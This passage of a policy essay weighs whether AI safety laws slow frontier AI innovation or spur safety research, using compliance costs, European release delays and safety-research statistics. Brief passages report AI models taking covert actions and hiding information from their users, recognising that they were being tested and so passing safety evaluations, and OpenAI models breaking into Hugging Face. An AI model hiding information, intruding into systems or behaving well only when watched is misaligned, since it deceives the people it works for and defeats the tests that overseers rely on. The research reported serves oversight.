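Jia, Jin and Wagman found in 2021 that venture capital investment in the EU had fallen relative to the United States after the GDPR. Martin and von Grafenstein put the drop in the number of deals at roughly 22% to 25% across this line of research, with young and data-reliant companies losing most. *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025) compares data-heavy industries with others in Europe and the United States from 2014 to 2019. In Europe's data-heavy industries, funding rounds with American investors and no European partner fell by 19.2% relative to the comparison groups. American investors also led fewer rounds. They often provide advice and contacts as well as money, so start-ups may lose that help along with the funding.

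Venture investment in the EU still grew in absolute terms until 2021. If American investors moved money from European start-ups to American ones, these estimates overstate the global loss.

The best-known claim about apps is less reliable. Janssen and colleagues found that about a third of the apps in Google's Play store disappeared around 2018, and that the number of new apps fell by half. They concluded that the GDPR had the unintended consequence of "slowing innovation", according to ITPro's *GDPR “slowing innovation” in the Android app market, research claims*. But Google was removing low-quality apps and changing its review process at the time, and Apple's store had no similar loss of apps. Google's removals could explain much of the fall.

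Research on cloud computing has a similar weakness. By 2020, European customers of one global provider stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing power than American customers, relative to earlier trends. The researchers inferred that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by 20%. Yet manufacturers fell behind far more than software firms, the opposite of what one would expect from a privacy law. American investment in AI also more than doubled between 2018 and 2020 while Europe's stagnated, so the AI boom may have caused the gap in cloud use.

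The evidence on drug trials is stronger, and trials depend on personal data that firms cannot easily replace. According to UCLA Anderson Review's *Unintentionally, EU Data Protections Impede Development of New Medicines*, Kang and Kao found that the drug companies with the most research in Europe before the law ran about 18% fewer mid-stage (Phase II) trials after it. The fall was immediate, so the pandemic cannot have started it. Trials also took longer. Companies formed fewer new partnerships and worked more with existing partners. That shut out young firms, which often need a larger partner to run a trial.

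How a country applies the law seems to matter too. One Nordic medical project "spent more time ensuring GDPR compliance than on actual research activities". In Finland, by contrast, the GDPR did no measurable harm to research that uses medical registries, but a later national law on health data did.

### From privacy rules to safety rules

The GDPR restricts the use of data, an input to AI research, whereas SB 53 and the similar state laws mostly add tasks, such as testing and reporting. A firm that cannot use the data it needs may have to abandon a project or change its method, while a testing requirement usually just makes the same project more expensive. Among safety proposals, the closest equivalent to the GDPR would be a cap on the computing power a laboratory may use, or perhaps the speed limit that Amodei wants.

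The GDPR moved inventors from one way of building AI to another, and most of the work with both approaches was capability research. The 1.6% rise in data-saving patents therefore can't be used to predict how much safety research a safety rule would produce.

Europe's experience with vague duties is more transferable. The GDPR sets principles and leaves firms to decide how to meet them, much as the narrow Porter hypothesis recommends. Martin and von Grafenstein conclude that, in practice, unclear principles and very large fines have often led to paralysis. Six years after the law took effect, nearly 80% of German companies had still not fully implemented it. Martin would loosen the rules, while von Grafenstein would keep most of them and clarify them. The AI Act also combines broad duties with fines that rise with global turnover, so it could have the same problem.

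The harm to small firms is less relevant to frontier AI because the GDPR applies to companies of every size, while the American frontier laws mostly exempt small developers.

All these estimates predate today's frontier models. Yoon and colleagues' data end in 2019, Blind and colleagues' in 2020 and those of *Data-Biased Innovation* in 2021, the year before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The GDPR may hinder innovation more now than it did then. In surveys by Bitkom, a German industry association, 14% of companies said in 2019 that the law had stopped or prevented an innovation project, and at least 56% said so in every later year. Bitkom's members have an interest in lighter rules, but the institute ZEW found a similar but smaller increase. In its surveys, 13% of German firms in the information sector said in 2020 that the law hindered or prevented their use of AI, and 24% said so in 2024.

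AI research has also changed. Many of the firms in these studies were developing AI for a particular product and could sometimes choose a method that needed less data. A frontier laboratory trains general models on enormous amounts of text and images and cannot go back to hand-written rules, so a strict limit on data might stall its research more than redirect it. Synthetic data gives it some room to adapt, but the patent records do not show how much, because they end too early and laboratories keep most training methods secret.

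## The argument that safety rules would cripple frontier AI

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off". Abiri (2025) quotes Vance in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* and disagrees with him. He also quotes OpenAI's warning to the US government about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030".

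The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, makes the economic case in a paper on state and local AI laws. When a company has a limited research budget, money spent complying with a rule can't fund other projects. Cato argues that in the long run society loses the "projects, products, and innovations that never materialize". AI can improve almost any industry, as electricity did, so a lost advance in AI would hold back many other fields. Cato accepts that not all regulation halts innovation.

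In its strongest form, the argument has five premises. Complying with a safety rule is expensive even for a rich laboratory. The laboratory covers the expense by cutting capability research. Required checks delay training or release. Rivals abroad or below the law's thresholds do not have to comply, so work moves to them. And the fixed cost of complying keeps out new firms that might have pushed the leaders to innovate. On this view, small losses grow because each advance helps researchers make the next one.

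An opponent doesn't need all five premises. A long enough delay could cripple a laboratory even if complying cost nothing.

### What compliance costs a large laboratory

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) gives the lowest published estimate of compliance costs for large models. It covers a strict draft of the European law and counts extra internal testing, an outside evaluation, technical documentation and a quality management system. For a model trained with 10²⁴ operations, these cost about €824,000, or 1.34% of the investment needed to build it. For a model a hundred times larger, they cost about €1.4 million, or 0.07% of an investment of €2 billion.

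The Future Society, which wanted stricter rules, called these costs negligible. It left out the cost of safety work that laboratories already did, which is reasonable when estimating the effect of a law. But it also left out the cost of fixing any problems found in testing, which could be far larger than the cost of the tests.

*Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a much higher figure, a 2021 estimate that the AI Act could account for up to 17% of the cost of an AI system. The 2021 draft of the law covered AI in high-risk uses such as recruitment and did not yet have rules for general-purpose models. A few hundred thousand euros is a large part of the cost of a small recruitment tool but a tiny part of the cost of a frontier model.

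Official estimates may also be too low. AEI's *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US?* asked three chatbots to act as compliance officers and estimate the first-year work required by a California rule on risk assessments. The official estimate was 120 hours. Claude and Grok estimated 400 to 580 hours, and ChatGPT estimated 90 to 250. Chatbots' guesses are weak evidence, but even 580 hours is only about a third of one employee's working year.

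Opponents can find better examples in older industries. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, report that the bank HSBC was spending $750 million to $800 million a year on complying with rules against financial crime, equal to a quarter of its American business's operating budget. In nuclear power, quality requirements add an estimated 23% to the cost of concrete and 41% to the cost of steel. Much of the rise in the cost of nuclear power came from safety rules that kept growing and changing, so an opponent can accept that today's AI laws cost little to follow and still worry that they will expand and become costly.

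A hypothetical laboratory shows how the different costs compare. It earns $50 billion a year, employs 500 people on compliance at $500,000 each (far more staff than The Future Society expected), and would raise its revenue by 20% with its next model.

| Cost | Basis | Amount | Share of yearly revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance staff for a year | Assumed | $250 million | 0.5% |
| Largest fine for one violation of SB 53 | Law | $1 million | 0.002% |
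| Largest fine under the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models | Law, 3% of global turnover | $1.5 billion | 3% |
| New model released one month late | Assumed 20% gain in revenue | $833 million | 1.7% |
| One month without any revenue | One twelfth of yearly revenue | $4.2 billion | 8.3% |

Releasing the new model a month late costs more than three times as much as a year of compliance staff. The laboratory can keep selling its older models during the delay, so it would lose the full $4.2 billion only if a regulator shut down its whole business for a month. Some of the $833 million in lost revenue would have paid for the computing power to serve customers. If half of it did, the lost profit would be about $417 million, still more than the compliance staff cost. The loss would be smaller if customers waited for the new model and larger if they switched permanently to a rival.

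Delay also affects how to read The Future Society's estimate, which assumes that five people spend about 5.3 months testing a model trained with 10²⁶ operations. If a law barred release until they had finished, this laboratory would lose about $4.4 billion in revenue, or roughly 3,000 times the cost of complying. In practice it would hire many more testers and start testing before training ended. Releasing even a week earlier would justify spending another $100 million on testing. A law that allows this is therefore much cheaper for developers than one that makes them all wait for a fixed period or for an understaffed regulator.

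Compliance may also become cheaper. O'Keefe and Frazier, who say they usually disagree about AI regulation, expect AI systems to take over many compliance tasks, such as running tests, compiling reports and watching for incidents. Automation would do less to shorten a waiting period fixed by law.

### Whether the money comes from research

Cato's argument assumes the research budget is fixed. A laboratory could instead cover the cost of compliance by accepting lower profits, raising more from investors or charging customers more. Even if it did cut research spending, the effect on progress would depend on what its researchers lack.

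Computing power accounts for most of AI companies' expenses, according to an analysis by the research group Epoch AI cited in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026). Employees who write compliance reports need little computing power, but their salaries could have paid for more of it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) puts the cost of a single frontier training programme in 2026 in the hundreds of millions of dollars. The 500 compliance employees in the example therefore cost about as much as one training programme, and an opponent of safety rules could fairly argue that the company gave up a model to employ them.

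But the same paper estimates that a one-gigawatt AI data centre costs almost $40 billion, and $250 million is about 0.6% of that. If the laboratory is short of chips, electricity or experienced researchers rather than money, cutting its compliance staff would do little for research in the short term. Safety tests that use many chips or take up its best researchers' time would compete with capability research much more directly.

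*How Would AI Regulation Change Firms' Behavior?* (Lee, Larsen and colleagues, 2020) offers some experimental evidence on how news of regulation affects company budgets. In August 2019, 1,245 American managers in healthcare, transport and retail each read one of five short texts, chosen at random. The control text discussed AI in business. The others described a proposed general law on AI, the approach of the industry's regulator, existing laws that applied to AI, or California's new privacy law. The managers then said how many business processes they would use AI for in the following year, and divided up an imaginary AI budget.

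| Text about | Change in planned uses of AI | Change in budget share for AI strategy | Change in budget share for AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed general AI law | −0.55 | +3.0 points | +0.1 points |
| Industry regulator | −0.39 | +2.2 points | −0.3 points |
| Existing law | −0.62 | +2.7 points | +0.3 points |
| Privacy law | −0.44 | +0.4 points | +0.6 points |

On average, managers planned to use AI in about 3.4 processes, so the texts reduced planned use by roughly 11% to 18%. The reduction was statistically significant for every text except the one about the industry's regulator. Three of the texts led managers to put two to three percentage points more of the budget into AI strategy, mostly taken from staff training and AI purchases. None of them significantly changed the share for research and development, which averaged 22%. This is only weak evidence against the idea that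 companies pay for regulation by cutting research, because the estimates are imprecise. The text about a general AI law could plausibly have lowered the research share by as much as four points or raised it by as much as four.

Planned use fell most after managers read the text about existing law, which contained no new rule. They may therefore have been reacting to a reminder of legal risk as much as to regulation itself. The control text also described AI's potential as "vast", while the text about a general AI law did not, and this could have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

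In Brookings' *How does information about AI regulation affect managers' choices?*, the same researchers point out that they measured managers' intentions, not their behaviour. Managers who had read about regulation also attached more importance to AI safety, and the trade-off between ethical concerns and adoption was sharper in smaller firms. The researchers suggest that a rule could slow innovation among companies that use AI while encouraging it among those that produce it. The survey is therefore better evidence that regulation could slow adoption than that it would slow frontier research. Slower adoption could still hurt laboratories by reducing their revenue.

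### Releases that came late to Europe

Companies have delayed some AI products in Europe, and the best data come from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation. GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Of these, 11% reached the EU later than the United States or not at all, and 7% reached the UK late or not at all. GovAI tentatively attributes 56 of the 68 delays and non-releases to regulation, and says the main obstacle was privacy law, especially where companies trained models on personal data. Nine cases had other causes, such as a shortage of computing power or an unfinished product.

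The best-known cases fit this pattern. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, describes Google's delay in releasing its chatbot Bard. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2024) covers Meta's pause and OpenAI's eventual European launch of its voice feature. Davies (2024), writing for Euronews, reports on a series of products delayed that year. The table adds two cases from 2026.

| Date | Product | What happened | Type of rule or reason |
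|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Google's chatbot Bard | Google postponed the European launch | Privacy: the Irish regulator had raised concerns |
| June 2024 | Upgrades to Meta's Llama | Meta held them back in Europe | Privacy: the Irish regulator had questioned training on public Facebook and Instagram posts |
| 2024 | Apple's AI features | Apple delayed them in the EU | Competition: Apple blamed the Digital Markets Act |
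| Autumn 2024 | OpenAI's Advanced Voice Mode | Available in the UK first; OpenAI announced the EU launch on 22 October | Unclear, possibly privacy |
| April 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos | Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations | Safety: the company's own decision |
| June 2026 | Anthropic's Mythos and Fable | Anthropic withdrew them | National security: US export controls |

GovAI found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed any release. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies delayed or withheld a publicly released model in the EU or the UK. But the Act's rules for general-purpose models had applied for only ten months when the data ended, and the EU could not yet enforce them.

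Some of the delays may have been political. CEPA reports that many European policymakers suspect companies of slowing their launches to undermine the rules, and experts raised the same possibility with Davies. The companies say they are being prudent. GovAI had to infer each cause from public sources, which makes it hard to distinguish a real legal obstacle from an excuse.

However, a cautious company could have good reason to wait. Suppose the $50 billion laboratory earns a fifth of its revenue in the EU. Releasing its new model there a month late would cost it about $167 million. If its lawyers saw a 10% chance that an immediate release would bring a $1.5 billion fine, the expected fine would be $150 million. The laboratory could then justify waiting almost a month for a clear answer from the regulator, even if the model turned out to be legal.

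The UK has kept privacy law broadly similar to the EU's but has had fewer delays, which suggests that the text of a law is only part of the problem. GovAI attributes the difference to the EU's more aggressive enforcement and slower guidance on how the law applies to language models.

Most of these cases involved products that companies had already built, so they are evidence of late release, not slower research. Some delays were also partial. Europeans waited 71 days for the web version of Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model in the world, but software developers there could use the model from the first day. Meta's case came closer to slowing research, because the company said the Irish regulator's requests had hindered its model's training.

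The clearest safety-related restrictions of 2026 were voluntary. Anthropic limited access to Mythos, and OpenAI did the same with GPT-5.5 Cyber and GPT Rosalind. If a law had required these limits, opponents might have blamed it for delays that the companies would have chosen anyway. However, a compulsory government evaluation before release, like the one the White House considered after Mythos, could hold back a model that its developer considered ready.

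### Laws that follow the customer

A developer could not avoid the AI Act by moving its researchers out of Europe, just as it could not avoid New York's law by moving them to Texas. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) explains that the Act's rules on systemic risk also apply to developers outside the EU that sell a model there. To avoid those rules, the laboratory in the example would have to give up $10 billion of revenue a year to save at most $250 million on compliance staff.

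In May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company might leave the EU if it could not comply with the coming AI rules. OpenAI was still launching products there in October 2024. Such a threat would be more credible from a company that had few European customers, or that had to weaken the model it sold elsewhere to comply.

Cato complains that large markets can impose their rules on everyone else, because companies find it easier to design a product for California than to make a separate version for each smaller state. It calls this the "Sacramento Effect", after California's capital. This is a serious objection to letting one state decide for the whole country, but it weakens the argument about relocation, because moving out of California achieves little if its rules reach companies everywhere.

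Wide reach also means a second law may add little to the cost of the first. Constantin (2026) points out in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that much of what Amodei proposed had already become law in Europe in August 2025. A laboratory that sells in Europe already has to do much of that work. An American law with the same requirements would therefore mainly add reporting and legal fees, though conflicting requirements would cost more.

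The strongest part of the relocation argument is that none of these laws applies to a Chinese laboratory that sells only in China. Regulated laboratories could therefore lose ground to unregulated ones even if no researcher or customer moved. Abiri replies that leads in AI are too short to justify giving up safety for them, noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems had shrunk from 9% to 2% in 13 months.

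But a narrow gap also supports the opponents' case, because a short delay can eliminate a short lead. CEPS wrote in June 2026 that open models, which anyone can download, were about six months behind the frontier. The laboratory that cut its capability research from 90 units to 85 would take about nine years to lose a six-month lead, if its rivals kept to their old pace. A rule that delayed the release of each finished model by 5.3 months would immediately eliminate almost all of its lead in public releases. The laboratory could still use the model internally during the delay, so its research lead would shrink much less.

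### Thresholds and new firms

Fixed costs weigh more heavily on small firms. In *The Adoption of AI and the Threat to Innovation*, a paper for the Montreal think tank MEI, Bentata and Bouzou (2026) cite a European Commission study of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which found that setting up the required management system could cost up to €240,000 for a business with one employee and €401,000 for one with 100. Per employee, the smaller business would pay about 60 times as much. Similarly, in The Future Society's figures for general-purpose models, the cost as a share of investment is about 19 times higher for the smallest model than for the largest.

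These figures are a good reason to worry about small companies that sell AI for recruitment or medicine. But at the frontier, the cost of training already keeps nearly everyone out. *Sovereign by necessity?* reports that the cost of the final training run has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and that on this trend a single run will cost more than $1 billion by 2027. A company that can pay for such a run can afford a few million dollars of tests.

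The American laws also spare new firms some of the burden. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates frontier models, explains that SB 53's $500 million threshold refers to revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up that had raised billions from investors but had little revenue would therefore face only the lighter duties, even if its model was among the largest.

Thresholds can discourage growth, however. Aghion, Bergeaud and van Reenen (2023), in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation*, studied French labour law, which becomes much more demanding once a firm has 50 employees. The firm must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, among other duties. Unusually many French firms stay just below 50 employees, and the share of firms that innovate falls sharply at the same point.

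Small firms might differ from larger ones for many reasons, so the researchers also looked at how firms responded when demand grew in their export markets. Such growth normally leads firms to innovate more, but firms just below the threshold responded much less, apparently because expanding would have brought them under the stricter rules.

Aghion and colleagues then used an economic model to estimate the national effect. They found that the rules acted like a tax of about 2.6% on profits and reduced innovation by about 5.7%, enough to cut annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. After 30 years, the economy would be about 3% smaller than without the rules. This supports the opponents' claim that a modest burden can have a larger effect on innovation and that the loss grows over time.

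Incremental inventions declined, but radical ones did not. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway has reason to attempt an invention ambitious enough to justify the extra cost. Frontier research may therefore suffer less than the average French firm's research did.

A fast-growing AI company also has much less reason to stop growing at a threshold. Suppose it has revenue of $490 million a year and would have to spend another $10 million a year on compliance once it passed $500 million. If it could grow by 50%, staying at its current size would save that $10 million but give up $245 million in extra revenue. If it could grow by only 3%, or about $15 million, it might well decide to stay small.

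A developer could also try to avoid the law by keeping its model's training just below 10²⁶ operations. SB 53 makes this harder by also counting the computing power used for later fine-tuning and other major changes. Developers can still disagree about which operations count, which leaves some room for manipulation. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) addresses this problem. A cluster of models just below the limit, like the cluster of French firms just below 50 employees, would be a sign of avoidance. But few developers train models of that size, and they often keep the amount of computing power secret, so a cluster would be hard to detect.

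Staying below the limit would be a poor strategy at the frontier. Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power used to train frontier models was growing four to five times a year. At that rate, a laboratory that stopped at 10²⁶ operations would, after two years, be using between one sixteenth and one twenty-fifth as much computing power as rivals that continued. Avoidance is more plausible among developers content to follow the leaders, because better methods let them reach last year's capabilities with less computing power. The technology industry group Chamber of Progress warns in Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California's AI Safety Law* that such thresholds could also catch harmless large systems and miss smaller ones that pose real risks.

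## The argument that safety rules would spur safety research

Some supporters of AI rules cite the Porter hypothesis. In *Let's not forget Porter's Hypothesis when regulating AI*, Chatterjee (2023) argues that regulation could encourage "safe" AI innovation. He points to his own research on dyes and chemicals, where regulation may have prompted innovation further up the supply chain. But he takes Porter to mean that rules hinder innovation in a young industry and help it later. If that is right, rules would probably hinder innovation in frontier AI for now, because the industry is very young.

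Carvão (2024) argues in *The Dual Imperative* that containing catastrophic risks will take inventions beyond today's best models, and that companies need regulation to give them a reason to look for them. Arbel (2026), in *Catalytic Regulation*, also wants laboratories to do more safety research but would start by rewarding it with tax credits and government contracts. He argues that such rewards impose no compliance costs and do not slow development.

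Spelled out in full, the argument for rules has six premises:

1. Laboratories do too little safety research, because other people would bear much of the harm from an accident.
2. The rule requires more than laboratories already do.
3. Meeting the rule takes new knowledge, not only documents.
4. Passing the required test means that a model is safer.
5. The supply of safety researchers and computing power can grow, and laboratories do not simply relabel existing work.
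6. The research also improves products, by enough to repay the cost of the rule.

The strong Porter hypothesis requires all six conditions. The weak version does not require the last, and it could hold even if the supply of researchers were fixed, since a laboratory could move people from capability research to safety research. But supporters who promise more safety without slowing progress much need the supply to grow.

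### Who bears the harm

Suppose a safety project costs $20 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a $10 billion accident by half a percentage point, saving society an expected $50 million a year. If the laboratory would lose only $2 billion in the accident, through damages and lost customers, the project is worth just $10 million a year to the laboratory, which will not pay for it. A legal duty to do the project would change that calculation, but a possible fine of $1 million, the most that SB 53 allows for one violation, would hardly affect it.

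Arbel points out that competitors can also copy a safety technique once its inventor publishes it, so the inventor pays for work that benefits its rivals too. These problems matter less for faults that mostly harm paying customers, because laboratories already have a commercial reason to fix them.

The laboratories' own statements are the best evidence that they do less safety research than they think they should. OpenAI publicly committed 20% of the computing power it had then secured to its safety team, but according to Arbel it later left the team with 1% to 2%. Anthropic published figures on its use of computing power in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* and said it would expect them to shift if laboratories coordinated on pacing. That suggests it would divide its resources differently if its rivals did the same. Both examples fit the premise,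 but they point to competition as the cause at least as much as to harm that falls on outsiders.

### How much safety research there is

Safety has a small share of AI research on every available measure, though the measures count different things.

| What was counted | Period | Safety's share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for AI research and development at Anthropic | 13–20 July 2026 | About 6% |
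| All staff at four laboratories | March 2026 | About 3.4% |
| Papers accepted at two leading machine-learning conferences | 2026 | 8.3% |
| AI papers worldwide | 2017–2022 | About 2% |

The computing figure is Anthropic's own estimate, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* summarises. It covers one week at one company. *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, relays Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, so the share does not measure total effort. For instance, if a safety researcher used a third as much computing power as a capability researcher, a 6% share of computing power would mean that about 16% of the researchers worked on safety.

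The staff figure comes from the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson, whose rough count found 373 safety staff among more than 11,000 employees. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* (2026), she wrote that investment in safety roles looked like "a rounding error" compared with the money going into more powerful systems. But the 11,000 include lawyers, accountants and salespeople, and commercial staff are a growing part of the total. Epoch AI found that sales and related roles had risen within a year from 17% to 31% of Anthropic's job openings and from 18% to 28% of OpenAI's. Safety's share of all staff can therefore fall while its share of researchers stays the same.

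Conference papers show the fastest growth in safety research. A language model classified every paper accepted at three leading conferences by its title and abstract. It labeled 0.3% as safety research in 2019 and 8.3% in 2026, though the 2026 figure covers only the two conferences that had taken place. For comparison, DailyAI's *Just 2% of AI research is looking at safety* (2024) describes a Georgetown University study that found about 2% of AI papers between 2017 and 2022 were safety research.

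However, a laboratory's publications can be a misleading guide to how much safety research it does. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026) used a language model to sort the titles of 59 OpenAI posts, 86 Anthropic posts and 233 Google DeepMind papers. Safety's share was rising at OpenAI and falling steadily at Anthropic, which has the stronger reputation for safety. Anthropic's share may have fallen only because its product teams had begun to publish more. The analysis also gives a short post the same weight as a major result.

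None of these figures proves that the share is too small, because that depends on what an additional safety researcher would achieve, which nobody has measured.

### Safety frameworks before and after the laws

A rule can spur research only if it requires something new. Before SB 53 took effect, twelve developers had published safety policies, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The first dated from September 2023. Developers reserved the right to change their policies as they learned more.

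SB 53 made this practice mandatory for large developers. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, goes somewhat further. Signing is voluntary but gives developers a recognised way to comply with the AI Act. Signatories whose models pose a systemic risk must write a safety framework and send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model's risks.

Two company frameworks have since moved in opposite directions. In 2024, Carvão described Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as requiring the company to stop scaling up its models if it breached its safety standards. Voss (2026), in *AI Safety Findings Keep Losing to Product Timelines*, reports that Anthropic downgraded this policy in February 2026 under competitive pressure. Voss writes for a small news site, and outsiders cannot easily check the motive. If the report is right, Anthropic loosened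 its framework within two months of SB 53 taking effect. The law allows this if the developer publishes the new version and gives its reasons. The law may even encourage developers to loosen their frameworks, because a promise the state can enforce is riskier to make than a voluntary one.

In August 2026, OpenAI stopped one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned training run on hold and introduced a new system for monitoring its riskiest work (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). It did this because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, and because in August it could not rule out that an unreleased model, Astra, had reached the "critical" level of cyber risk in OpenAI's own framework.

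Nobody appears to have isolated the effect of SB 53 or the EU code on any of these changes. Even without any law, competition would explain Anthropic's change, and the attack on Hugging Face would explain OpenAI's.

Stronger rules could spur more safety research. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers publish regular reports on their overall risk and have at least one qualified independent evaluator review them in public. Anthropic says this goes further than the laws of California and New York. Illinois will require a yearly outside audit from 2028. The federal government has taken a softer approach. In *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, Wheeler (2026) complains that the president's accord with AI companies lets them define their own oversight.

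Supporters sometimes defend a safety rule by arguing that it would add little to costs. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated that the American proposals would add 1% to 2%, comparing about $25 million of internal testing with $25 billion of training, though those figures give only 0.1%. Strange Loop Canon's *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China* objects that laboratories already spend enormous sums on testing, monitoring and research that makes models work better with people. It adds that the low estimate assumes the work a rule requires can be kept strictly separate from the rest of a laboratory's work.

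Even a rule that costs laboratories little could prompt a meaningful increase in safety research, because safety starts from a low base. If a laboratory that gives safety 6% of its research computing power moved one more percentage point to it, its safety research would grow by a sixth, while everything else would shrink by about 1%. If it moved only 0.1 points, safety research would grow by less than 2%. Either increase depends on the money reaching researchers, and a laboratory can spend it on reports instead.

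### Documents or discoveries

A developer can publish a framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers and pay an auditor without learning anything new about AI. But nobody yet knows how to show reliably that a highly capable model will stay under human control. Current laws mostly require developers to document how they assess and reduce the risk, and rarely specify how low the risk must be.

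Arbel thinks a demanding mandate would be premature for this reason. He writes that AI does not yet have its "three-point seat belt", the design that Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors use. The United States required seat belts in new cars in 1968, so the law spread an invention that already existed. An AI rule could likewise spread the best current safeguards to every laboratory, which would make AI safer without prompting much research.

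The growth in safety papers also began too early for the laws to have caused it. The share rose especially fast between 2023 and 2024, before SB 53 existed. The topics do not closely match the laws either. Of the 2,328 safety papers at the three conferences since 2019, 657 were about interpretability and 457 about training models to behave as intended. Only 55 were about testing for dangerous abilities and 53 about monitoring, although frontier laws rely heavily on both. A rule might therefore change which safety problems researchers study more than it increases the total amount of safety research.

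OpenAI's pause is a better example of a requirement that led to new work. The company could not show that Astra was below a threshold set in its framework. It used the two weeks to strengthen its research systems and attack them to find weaknesses, then ran smaller training jobs to test its safeguards. OpenAI chose the threshold itself, but SB 53 now requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. The law may therefore have made the threshold harder to ignore, though outsiders cannot tell how much that mattered.

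### When a higher score does not mean more safety research

A law might set a target, such as a minimum score on a safety test. If models get better at the test simply by becoming more capable, a laboratory can meet the target with capability research.

*Safetywashing* (2024) found that around half of the safety tests it examined largely tracked capability. It condensed each model's results on capability tests into a single score, then compared the models' scores, and the computing power used to train them, with their results on safety tests.

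| Relationship with general capability | Areas of safety testing |
|---|---|
| Strongly positive | Alignment, scalable oversight, truthfulness, resistance to a fixed set of attacks |
| Weak | Bias, calibration (whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy), resistance to attacks that adapt |
| Negative | Sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), risk of helping to make weapons |

Suppose the law requires a score of 65 on a truthfulness test, and a model with no special safety work scores 30 points plus half its capability score. A model with a capability score of 70 would then pass without any special safety work.

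| Model | Capability | Expected test score | Actual test score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, a lot of safety research | 50 | 55 | 63 | Fails |
| Larger model, no safety research | 80 | 70 | 70 | Passes |
| Largest model, carelessly trained | 90 | 75 | 68 | Passes |

The smaller model still fails the safety rule after its developer raised its score by eight points through safety research, while the largest model passes despite scoring seven points below what its capability would predict. The smaller model's developer could comply fastest by building a bigger model, so the rule would reward capability research.

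Greater truthfulness is an improvement however a developer achieves it, but a rule requiring it adds nothing if the developer would have made the improvement anyway, as is the case here. Tests for weapons risk are more promising for a regulator because more capable models do worse on them. A laboratory that has to keep that risk down while its models improve must do real safety work.

In April 2026, Arbel still cited the overlap between safety tests and capability as a reason clear standards are hard to write. Another problem that has become prominent is that models may behave well because they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI trained models not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from the people they work for. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from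 13% to 0.4%, but the models also recognised more often that they were being tested, which accounted for part of the improvement. A laboratory's model could pass a test required by law for the same reason, even if the laboratory did not intend to cheat.

### More safety research, or the same work under another name

Safety research can grow quickly if enough people want to do it. The conferences accepted nine safety papers in 2019 and about 1,000 in 2026. Most of the growth came from outside the organisations and funders that specialise in safety. Of the 954 papers from 2026 whose full text was available, 150 had a visible connection to one of them. This suggests that researchers from other fields can move into safety within a few years, although some may have described familiar work in fashionable terms.

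AI systems may increase the supply of safety research labor even faster. IT之家 reports that Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work by August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of the task while people supervised. If AI can do safety research too, a shortage of people will matter less, and computing power will become the main limit.

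That computing power need not come from capability research. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a laboratory that can also take it from customers, who then get less service, without changing the dates of new capabilities. In the baseline case, the author assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, and early safety research using customers' computing power lowers it to 51%. Also cutting capability research would lower it by at most one more percentage point under the rules he tested. These probabilities depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research produces results, which nobody knows. But the model describes a way to expand safety research without slowing capability research, at least if the laboratory can tolerate disappointing its customers.

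Relabelling is harder to rule out. If a law required 10% of research computing power to go to safety, a laboratory at 6% could reclassify work on following instructions that uses another 4% and carry on as before. Arbel recognises this danger for his proposed tax credit, but replies that laboratories already invest as much as they want in capabilities, so an elaborate scheme to divert a modest subsidy would make no economic sense and could damage their reputation. That is a reasonable answer to the fear that subsidies would pay for extra capability research, but it doesn't address laboratories claiming the credit for work they were going to do anyway, which takes no elaborate scheme.

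Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a way to check how much of a company's computing power goes to capability research. Each company would log all its computing work, including who ran it, on which model and with what data, and would then classify the work as capability research or something else. In their illustration, capability research takes 66% of a company's computing power without pacing and 20% with it. They argue that the basic system is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because companies would have strong reasons to cheat, but that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%.

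Auditors could verify a drastic cut in capability research much more easily than the modest increase in safety research that most supporters of today's laws expect. An error of six percentage points would hardly obscure a fall from 66% to 20%, but it would be as large as safety's entire share of Anthropic's research computing power in July.

### What safety measures cost and what they earn

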